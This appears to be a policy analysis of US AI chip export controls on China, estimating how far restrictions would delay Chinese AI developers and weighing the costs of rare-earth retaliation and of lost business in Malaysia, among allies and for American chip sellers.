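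Even after China's chip stock catches up, China still has to make up the computing it missed. A chip missing from 2027 would also have worked in 2028 and 2029, and an extra chip made in 2030 comes too late to do that work. If the designation removes three quarters and domestic output rises by half, then in early 2030 China's stock passes the level it would have had without the designation, but its total computing to date doesn't catch up until the first half of 2031.

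On these numbers, someone who thinks the next three years of AI will decide most of what matters should therefore support the designation, while someone who cares about the balance in 2035 has good reason to oppose it, even if both accept every figure in the table.

### From chips to months

Suppose a country's compute would have grown by a factor g each year, and a restriction leaves it with a fraction f at every date. The country reaches any given level late, by the time it takes to grow by a factor of 1/f:

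f × g^delay = 1, so delay = ln(1/f) / ln(g) years

If a country's compute grows threefold a year and the restriction halves it, the delay is ln(2) / ln(3) = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months. Faster growth shortens the delay because the country regains the lost compute sooner.

The estimated delay therefore depends heavily on g, the growth rate of compute, and estimates of g vary widely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025, which is about fourfold growth a year. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports a forecast by the market research firm IDC that China's AI computing capacity will rise from 1,037 to 2,782 exaflops between the end of 2025 and 2028, or 1.4 times a year. (An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. The first figure is equivalent to about a million H100s, so it presumably leaves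 out most smuggled and rented chips.) Halving compute delays development by six months at the first rate and about two years at the second.

A leading developer's compute can grow faster than its country's, because the developer can take a larger share of the country's chips each year. Epoch AI thinks that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers, so their share has room to rise, though not indefinitely. A g of around 3 or 4 is therefore suitable for estimating when a top Chinese developer can train a given model. Estimates of when China as a whole can do a given amount of AI work should use the country's own growth, which is about 1.6 times a year up to 2029 in the account above.

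The formula also leaves out software. If developers learn each year to get the same result from a third of the compute, a country's effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 a year, and halving its chips delays it by only 3.8 months. But developers find those improvements by running experiments, which also need chips, so the delay is probably between 3.8 and 7.6 months.

### Three scenarios

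The leaky scenario removes a quarter of foreign compute, and the tight scenario removes three quarters. Neither changes domestic output. The strong substitution scenario also removes three quarters of foreign compute but raises domestic output by half in every year, which is optimistic for Huawei before 2029.

| China's compute, in millions of H100-equivalents | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 | End of 2030 |
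|---|---|---|---|---|
| No designation | 7.6 | 10.9 | 17.9 | 38.9 |
| Leaky | 6.9 | 9.7 | 16.2 | 36.7 |
| Tight | 5.4 | 7.2 | 12.7 | 32.2 |
| Strong substitution | 5.9 | 8.4 | 16.4 | 45.4 |

The share of compute lost is greatest at the end of 2028. With g at 3, a leading developer would then be delayed by 1.3 months in the leaky scenario, 4.6 months in the tight one and 2.9 months with strong substitution. With g at 1.6, the country as a whole would be delayed by 3, 11 and 7 months respectively.

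Even these estimates may be too short in the tight scenario, because the formula treats f as fixed and the gap widens at first. The delay can also be read directly from the table. Without a designation, China would have had 7.6 million at the end of 2027. In the tight scenario it reaches that number a little after the end of 2028, about 13 months later.

Changing one input at a time in the tight scenario shows which of them matter.

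| Change | Delay to a leading developer, end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6 months |
| The designation removes a quarter instead of three quarters | 1.3 months |
| Domestic output is 50% higher | 2.9 months |
| Compute grows fourfold a year | 3.6 months |
| Compute grows 1.4 times a year | 15 months |
| China rents 9 million H100-equivalents at the start, not 1 million | 7.9 months |
| Software also triples what each chip can do every year | 2.3 months |

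Growth matters most, followed by enforcement. The rental figure of 9 million is the upper end of King's range, which starts at 670,000. It is probably far too high, but nobody outside the cloud companies can rule it out, so a government could learn more from one good survey of its own cloud providers than from another year of studying Huawei. By 2030 the order of importance changes, because domestic output then makes up half of China's compute and the other inputs have little effect.

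China does not catch up with the United States in any of the scenarios. Even with strong substitution, its total compute stock in 2030 is less than half of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2028 alone. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* is more optimistic about China, projecting that its share of world compute will rise from 11% to about 15% by 2031. But the forecast measures compute in gigawatts, and Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work, so China's share looks larger than it would in H100-equivalents.

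### What the gap between models shows

All of this assumes that developers with less compute make worse models, or make them later. One way to check is to compare how far Chinese models trail American ones with how much compute each side has.

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four or more than 14. By the formula, if compute grows fourfold a year, a developer seven months behind has 45% of the leader's compute. To have 45% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, a Chinese developer would have needed about 760,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of all the compute in China. It is hard to believe that a start-up like Moonshot had that much. Epoch AI also finds that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, which suggests a much lower figure.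 A developer with a tenth of OpenAI's compute should be 20 months behind.

Chinese developers do far better than their compute would predict. If their models always lagged by seven months for every 20 months' lag in compute, the 4.6-month delay in the tight scenario would shrink to about 1.6 months. This calculation is crude, but it is the strongest reason to doubt that a designation would cause a long delay.

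Estimates of the current gap depend on the tests used. In April 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier. It estimated an ability score for each model from the tasks the model solved, and it chose its tests before seeing any results. On DeepSeek's own tests, V4 was about two months behind. The difference comes mostly from tests that developers can't see in advance. V4 scored 97% on a public maths contest, compared with 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 44% compared with 78% on an unpublished test of converting software from one programming language to another.

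*How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern in 17 tests of models whose weights anyone can download, a group that Chinese developers now lead. Those models were eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six on public ones. This is also why Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap has closed almost completely, and why China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3%. A three-point difference on a test that both sides have nearly mastered could correspond to almost any number of months.

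### The case of Kimi K3

The best evidence against the restrictions is Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. It beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in a ranking of front-end coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) concluded that the US had lost its lead. According to Fortune (2026), analysts hadn't expected a Chinese model that strong until early 2027, so forecasts of a delay based on export controls were off by about half a year.

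More careful readers still saw a gap, though a smaller one. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, cut its estimate of the lag from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5, and credited Moonshot with doing the familiar things well: more data, better algorithms and a better design. Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the lag at at least four months and more likely six, and added that the months are "denser now". Epoch AI's figures support this. They show open models four months and eight points behind on its index of ability in 2026. At the 14 points a year it measured for the frontier since late 2024, eight points would take about seven months, so the frontier has apparently sped up. When that happens, a country whose lag stays the same in months falls further behind in what its models can do.

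K3 is limited evidence for two reasons. First, Moonshot trained it while Chinese firms could still rent Nvidia chips abroad without a licence, so it shows what developers can do under leaky controls but not what they would do under tight ones. Second, Zvi judged K3 to be somewhat distilled, meaning that it was trained partly on the answers of a better model. Distillation saves a great deal of compute because the leading developer has already worked out what a good answer looks like. A developer can only distil from an existing model, though, so the method can shorten a lag but can't by itself produce a lead.

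Zvi also thought that K3 lagged most in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. This stage usually needs the most compute in one run, so one would expect a shortage to show there.

### What Chinese developers say about shortages

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its late-2025 paper on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek wrote that the model had narrower general knowledge than its rivals because it was trained with less compute. Developers have some reason to blame a compute shortage, since it excuses a weaker model. But they also have a reason not to, because admitting that the controls hurt gives the US government an argument for keeping them.

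The most specific report came a week after the rental rule took effect. According to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas compute. This is a worst case, because the rule still allows rentals below its threshold or under a licence.

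Moonshot's forecast happens to fit the formula fairly well. If a new model takes a fixed amount of computing, doubling the time between models means that Moonshot expects to have half its compute or less. When compute grows threefold a year, the formula gives a delay of 7.6 months for a halving, against the extra six that Moonshot fears. In the formula, a one-off loss causes a one-off delay. But if Moonshot's interval stayed at 12 months, it would be six months late with the next model, a year late with the one after, and so on. That would happen only if its compute stopped growing after the cut.

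The same article describes a second case that is harder to interpret. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source blamed the delay partly on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards against distillation, and said the new compute rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.AI has since released GLM-5.4, built on a model a quarter of that size, and says a new design lets it match models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If so, it is a good example of a shortage leading developers to get more out of what they have, as Lancashire's machine makers did with Indian cotton. Chinese models were already getting bigger before this. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, described developers moving to very large models in June, helped by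 lower costs and eager investors.

The safeguards and the rental rule support each other, because blocking distillation means a follower needs more compute to reach the same point just when it has less. On the reasoning above, the ratio of seven months' lag to 20 would move towards one, and the 1.6-month estimate would rise back towards 4.6 months. How far they move depends on how well the safeguards work, and nobody has published a measurement of that.

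### Training, serving and military use

A shortage doesn't fall equally on everything a country does with AI.

Training a top model takes many chips in one place, but only a modest share of a country's total. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4 at once. If it cared enough, the Chinese government could give the best chips to one or two developers. Losing a third of national compute would then not delay the top model, because the loss would fall on other users. In practice, chips belong to competing companies, and a company that loses rented clusters can't simply take over a rival's.

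Replacements for Nvidia's chips are also weakest for training large models. Huawei compensates for slow chips by linking more of them, and plans a system of up to 8,192 this quarter. But chips at opposite ends of that system communicate over shared links that can become congested, while the 72 chips in one of Nvidia's racks can all exchange data at full speed. Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to tell whether such a system trains large models efficiently.

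By contrast, concentrating compute does not help a company serve users, because the compute needed rises with the number of users and the length of the answers. A company with a third less compute has to answer fewer questions, use a smaller model or charge more. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between serving and research in 2025. Chinese chips do best at serving, because memory speed matters more there. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven tests, so Chinese developers already need less compute per answer.

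A chip shortage in China barely limits how many people abroad use Chinese models. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so a company in Brazil can run them on its own Nvidia chips. But Moonshot doesn't get paid for that use the way OpenAI gets paid for ChatGPT, and low revenue is one reason Chinese developers can't buy more compute.

Military use is the official reason for the controls, and it is probably the use that a shortage delays least. One per cent of China's compute at the end of 2026 would be 45,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run a finished model for a great many analysts, and the army would get priority. But priority can't give the army a better model than Chinese developers have made, and for military purposes the gap with American models may be wider than the averages suggest. A joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the latest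 American models on cyber tasks, such as writing code that exploits a security flaw. The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training on another model's answers, may explain it. This is plausible because American developers try to stop their models from giving such answers, which leaves less to train on. However, UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, had previously found that the lag of open models on cyber tasks was shrinking, from between six and ten months to between four and seven.

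The shortage could limit military use if hacking or intelligence work came to involve running hundreds of thousands of AI agents at once. That work would then need compute on the scale of a consumer service, and 45,000 chips would meet little of the demand.

### What to watch

Several indicators would show within three years whether the restrictions are delaying AI development. The thresholds in the table are rough judgements, but a government would be wise to write down similar ones before it acts.

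| Measure | Now | Sign that the target is slowing | Sign that it is substituting | When it would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent for Nvidia chips inside China compared with elsewhere | A B300 cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 in late November on one international index | Rents rise in China while they fall outside | The difference closes as Chinese chips take over the work | Within months |
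| Time between Moonshot's major releases | Six months | Nine months or more | Back to six, on Chinese chips | One year |
| Lag on unpublished tests | Eight months (CAISI, on DeepSeek V4) | More than ten | Less than six | One to two years |
| Memory wafers that CXMT puts into HBM each month | 30,000 expected by the end of 2026 | Below 55,000 at the end of 2027 | Above 100,000 before the end of 2028 | One to two years |
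| What developers choose when they can get both | Nvidia | Still Nvidia | Huawei, without orders from Beijing | Two to three years |

The fall in the B300's rental price is consistent with Asian data centres losing Chinese tenants and looking for American ones, but rents could also be falling because the supply of chips has grown. Comparing these rents with prices inside China can help distinguish the two explanations.

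Release dates have a similar flaw, because the crackdown on distillation and the rental rule came at nearly the same time and both would slow a developer down. Comparing companies can partly separate their effects. A developer that trained on rented chips in Malaysia faces both measures, while one with its own data centres in China faces only the crackdown. If the first falls behind the second during 2027, the rental rule is probably the cause. Juhász used the same method to compare northern and southern France.

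If the first two rows and the memory figures point in opposite directions, the memory figures are the better guide to 2030. They are also the earliest sign of what Huawei will produce, because Epoch AI assumes about five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the chip that uses it.

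## Counting retaliation and the costs to other countries

By current estimates, a country-wide rule would set a leading Chinese AI developer back by one to five months at the end of 2028. The costs are harder to estimate. Some depend on how Beijing responds, and others fall on companies in Malaysia or the Netherlands that had no say in the rule.

### How China won a suspension in 2025

The United States had no reason to fear retaliation when Treasury designated Nauru. China, however, refines most of the world's rare earths, and it used export controls on them against the United States twice in 2025.

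The first time was in April, during a tariff war, when China began to require a licence for each export of seven rare earths. According to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), these include dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers need for the strong magnets in electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles.

The second time followed an American export rule. Until then the Entity List had restricted only the companies that BIS named. On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed firms, the same test Treasury has long applied to its sanctions lists. A listed Chinese chipmaker could no longer buy American machines through an unlisted subsidiary.

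On 9 October China announced much wider controls, covering five more rare earths, some processing equipment and some battery materials. *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (AsiaOne, 2026) also lists certain industrial diamonds. The controls extended to goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as American rules apply to foreign-made chips.

President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, then met President Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of October. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2025), the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November. In exchange, China suspended its October controls and promised general licences so that American users and their suppliers could buy rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. China kept its April licence requirements.

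The Affiliates Rule had lasted six weeks. BIS wrote the suspension so that the rule would return automatically at the end of the year. China's pause also had an end date, so its controls would return too if nobody acted.

### The truce and the rental rule

The truce was due to end on 10 November 2026. Trump and Xi had agreed in September to prolong it, and each side did so for only two months. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reports that BIS kept the Affiliates Rule suspended until 10 January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) lists what Beijing continued to hold back until the same date:

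- the October 2025 export controls;
- a 24% tariff on American goods, though a 10% tariff stays in force;
- measures against 11 American firms on one blacklist and 16 on another;
- port fees on ships linked to the United States;
- sanctions on five US-linked units of Hanwha Ocean, a South Korean shipbuilder.

A week after China's announcement, BIS published its rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026), but neither ministry named a measure or a date. News came on 24 November that Beijing had extended a separate pause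 on its curbs on gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to 27 January 2027 (Open Magazine, *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026).

In 2025, Chinese retaliation got an American export control suspended in six weeks, but Washington gave up only its newest rule and kept the chip controls it had built up since 2022. In 2026, Washington imposed a harsher control in the middle of a truce, and Beijing still seems to have renewed a concession afterwards. Opponents of chip restrictions can cite the first episode and supporters the second. The two are compatible, because Beijing can evidently force a suspension but doesn't try every time.

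Beijing may also be waiting. The truce ends 38 days before the deadline for data centres to get a licence for their existing Chinese customers, so Beijing can let the pause lapse before its developers have lost most of their rented compute. It can also retaliate without ending the truce, by issuing the April licences slowly. Rare-earth shipments are still far below their level before the trade war, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), which quotes a former Chinese official saying that Beijing will keep its promises "step by step". Beijing can deny that a delay is retaliation, and officials can speed up or slow down licences for individual companies.

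None of the five countries that Treasury designated under Section 311 supplied anything comparable. Iran comes closest, since it can threaten oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz, but that takes a navy and a willingness to fight, while China can retaliate just by denying export licenses.

A full return of the Chinese controls could halt production of goods from smartphones to F-35 fighter jets, according to Alternet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026). That is the worst case, and Alfaro and colleagues found that firms can eventually avoid most of the loss through redesign. But redesign took years after 2010, and a factory that runs out of magnets stops within weeks. The trade deal is also at risk. The two governments have proposed tariff cuts on $60 billion of trade, including about $17 billion of American farm goods, but have not yet finalised them.

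China's leverage, like America's, would probably fall steeply once other suppliers took even a modest share of the market. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to take a large stake in MP Materials, which owns the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The guarantee protects the company from the kind of price collapse that ruined earlier investors when China resumed exports. A government planning a country-wide rule would be wise to make similar arrangements several years ahead.

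### Malaysia and the other four countries

Malaysia has the most to lose of the five countries that now need licences. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, it approved RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) of data centre and cloud projects, 35% of all approved investment, according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

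Malaysia's government chose to comply. On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on the Entity List, and Malaysia's trade ministry had data centre operators told not to host or serve them. Within ten days DayOne, a large operator, had dropped Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate Speedmatrix, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). Malaysia's incentives are fairly plain, since American companies are its largest foreign investors, at about RM60 billion this year against RM38 billion from China.

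Singapore's prime minister has said that the country is working with the United States on enforcement, although its police had complained of getting little help in return. The governments of Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil appear to have said much less in public. The rule requires the same licences for all five countries, but suppliers have been less strict with Brazil. Nvidia halted server shipments only to the four in South-East Asia.

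Investors in Malaysia have become choosier but have not left. A property consultant in Johor, the state with most of the new data centres, told Mustaffa that projects would struggle to get funding if they depended on Chinese customers or had no clear way to comply. A former project manager said that up to half of the capacity operators in the region had signed up for might never appear. Some of that capacity was doubtful anyway. The manager said operators lock in the price by reserving more electricity than they need, because the profit can exceed the penalty for not using it.

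The most concrete figure for the damage is the $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that SemiAnalysis, as reported by AIAIAI.FYI, says has been delayed or cancelled since the rule. At the late-November price of $7.19 an hour for an Nvidia B300, that would rent about 200,000 of the chips for a year, or 67,000 for three years. The figure overstates the loss if any delayed contracts go ahead once licences arrive, but it also leaves out projects that nobody will now propose.

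For comparison, Lagarda and Verastegui put the cost of being grey-listed at about 1% of a year's GDP. Kida and Paetzold's higher figure, 7.6% of quarterly GDP, is about 1.9% of a year's GDP for each quarter that the effect lasts. Malaysia's GDP is about RM2 trillion, so the first would be RM20 billion and the second RM38 billion a quarter. A sixth of the data centre investment approved in Malaysia this year is worth RM20 billion, and nearly a third is worth RM38 billion. Losing either amount would be serious for Malaysian builders and landowners, but the country would lose less than the full amount because most of the cost of an AI data centre goes on imported chips. American-headquartered companies can still build there without a chip licence, so they may take over some of the investment.

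The AI Diffusion Rule provoked a broader reaction. Its middle tier contained about 120 countries, including 17 of the EU's 27 members. The European Commission objected on the day BIS announced the rule, arguing that selling chips to Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. When the Commerce Department dropped the rule four months later, it cited harm to relations with dozens of countries in that tier as one reason.

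Listing five countries antagonises fewer governments than listing 120. But the argument for the broad rule was that smugglers can't move to the next country if every country has a cap. Under the narrower rule, Washington will have to add countries as smuggling moves, and each addition will be an unexpected setback for someone who has just built a data centre there.

### What the sellers lose

Nvidia sold about $17 billion of products in China in the year to January 2025, 13% of its revenue. Washington then stopped sales of the H20, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion of H20 chips and materials it could not sell elsewhere. AMD expected to lose $1.5 billion of sales in 2025. Applied Materials, the largest American maker of chipmaking tools, forecast that the Affiliates Rule would cost it $600 million over the following financial year, but the rule was suspended before most of that loss could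 happen.

Critics of the controls argue that such losses weaken American research. Nvidia spent about a tenth of its revenue on research that year, so if its research budget follows its sales, losing $17 billion of sales would cut research spending by $1.7 billion. Jensen Huang has put the potential Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, and losing all of that would cut research spending by about $5 billion a year. The lost sales also go to Huawei, which spends some of the money on catching up.

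The counterargument is that Nvidia has sold the chips to other customers. The chip shortage lets it do so for now, except with products designed for China. Nvidia's revenue also rose from $130 billion to about $216 billion over the following year, although H20 sales nearly stopped. That growth is weaker evidence than the shortage, because Nvidia might have grown even faster with sales to China.

The reply is weaker for toolmakers. China has recently accounted for roughly a third of sales at the large American toolmakers, and no other country is about to build as many new factories for older chips. This is a problem for a government that follows the advice to restrict tools first, because the controls that most limit China's own production also hurt the sellers most.

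Beijing's own policy makes the present cost to Nvidia much smaller than $50 billion. Only $1–2 billion of licensed H200s had reached China by November. A ban would end those sales and Washington's 25% fee on them, which amounts to $250–500 million. Sellers have more at stake in diverted chips. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of that trade in 2026, and Nvidia earns the same from a server whether it stays in Malaysia or is diverted.

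### Whether excluded countries turn to China

Critics of the Diffusion Rule warned that countries denied American chips would build their AI on Chinese technology and stay with it. The argument has some merit because developers who learn one company's software tools are slow to switch, so a country that turns to Huawei because of a shortage in 2026 might still be buying from it in 2036.

Supporters reply that China has hardly any AI chips to sell. Malaysia's 117 data centres have a planned maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. Huawei's entire 2026 output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, which would draw 1,100 megawatts in ordinary servers, less than 5% of Malaysia's planned maximum. The comparison gives only the scale, because many of the data centres won't run AI and some will never reach full size. Chinese buyers are already queuing for Huawei's chips, so to supply Malaysia, Beijing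 would have to make its own developers wait.

Even a small shipment of chips can earn the supplier considerable goodwill. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips in a national AI system, and the minister's office withdrew the statement a day later. BIS had warned the week before that using Ascend chips anywhere could break American export rules. The episode supports both sides, because Malaysia was interested in Chinese chips even though it could buy Nvidia's, and American pressure was enough to stop the deployment, or at least to stop Malaysia from discussing it publicly.

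The supporters' reply holds only for a limited time. If Huawei's 2030 output matches Epoch AI's optimistic calculation, the company could export a few million H100-equivalents and still supply its home market far better than it does today. Chinese models already run on Nvidia chips abroad, so China can gain influence in AI before then without exporting any hardware.

### What four allies must do

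Washington can restrict American chips by itself, but it needs four other governments to keep China from replacing them.

| | What the restriction needs | What complying puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | No advanced lithography machines for China, and limits on servicing the older ones that SMIC uses | About a third of ASML's machine sales in 2025 |
| Japan | Limits on chipmaking tools at the same time as the American ones, not six months later | Tool sales, and rare earths, which China squeezed in 2010 |
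| South Korea | No HBM for Huawei, including through distributors | Samsung's and SK Hynix's large memory factories in China |
| Taiwan | Checks on who designs the chips that TSMC makes, and on where AI servers really go | Orders from chip designers who can't prove what their chips are for |

Taiwan has gone furthest, putting Huawei and SMIC on its own export control list in June 2025. The November 2026 rule adds to its firms' work because, as Morrison Foerster explains, it gives foundries and chip packagers fewer ways to show that a design from an affected country isn't a restricted AI chip. A Singaporean start-up designing an ordinary advanced processor may therefore find it harder to get the chip made, even if it has no Chinese customers.

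The Netherlands has had the worst experience so far. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips, came under the Affiliates Rule because its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was already on the Entity List. The day after the rule took effect, the Dutch government took power to block the company's decisions, citing bad management and denying that it acted under American pressure. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packages most of its chips. Carmakers on three continents ran short of parts that cost a few cents each, and Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico. China eased the block after the October summit, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

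European and Japanese carmakers thus lost production within weeks because of a dispute between the United States and China, and the United States negotiated the solution. Allied governments will remember that when Washington next asks them to match its controls. They also have their own reasons to keep their technology out of Chinese weapons, and some are safer joining a restriction shared by many countries than imposing one alone, because China would find it harder to punish them individually.

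### Costs under weak and strict enforcement

The two enforcement scenarios used earlier remove a quarter and three quarters of China's foreign compute. Their benefits differ much more than their costs.

| | Weak enforcement | Strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to a leading Chinese developer, end of 2028 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months |
| Chinese retaliation | Rare-earth pause and $60 billion tariff deal at risk | The same, perhaps with a stronger response |
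| Cloud business delayed or cancelled | $12.58 billion in the first 16 days | Probably more after the February deadline |
| Licensed chip sales that would end | Up to $1–2 billion at Beijing's present limits | The same |
| Diverted server sales that would end, at the 2026 rate | About $3 billion | About $8 billion |

Suppliers stopped shipping, banks froze loans and Beijing threatened countermeasures within days of the announcement, before BIS could have inspected anything. Apart from diverted sales, a weakly enforced rule therefore brings nearly all the costs of a strictly enforced one, but less than a third of the delay. Washington's cheapest improvement is probably to hire more inspectors, since even fifty more in South-East Asia would cost a tiny fraction of the business the rule has already held up.
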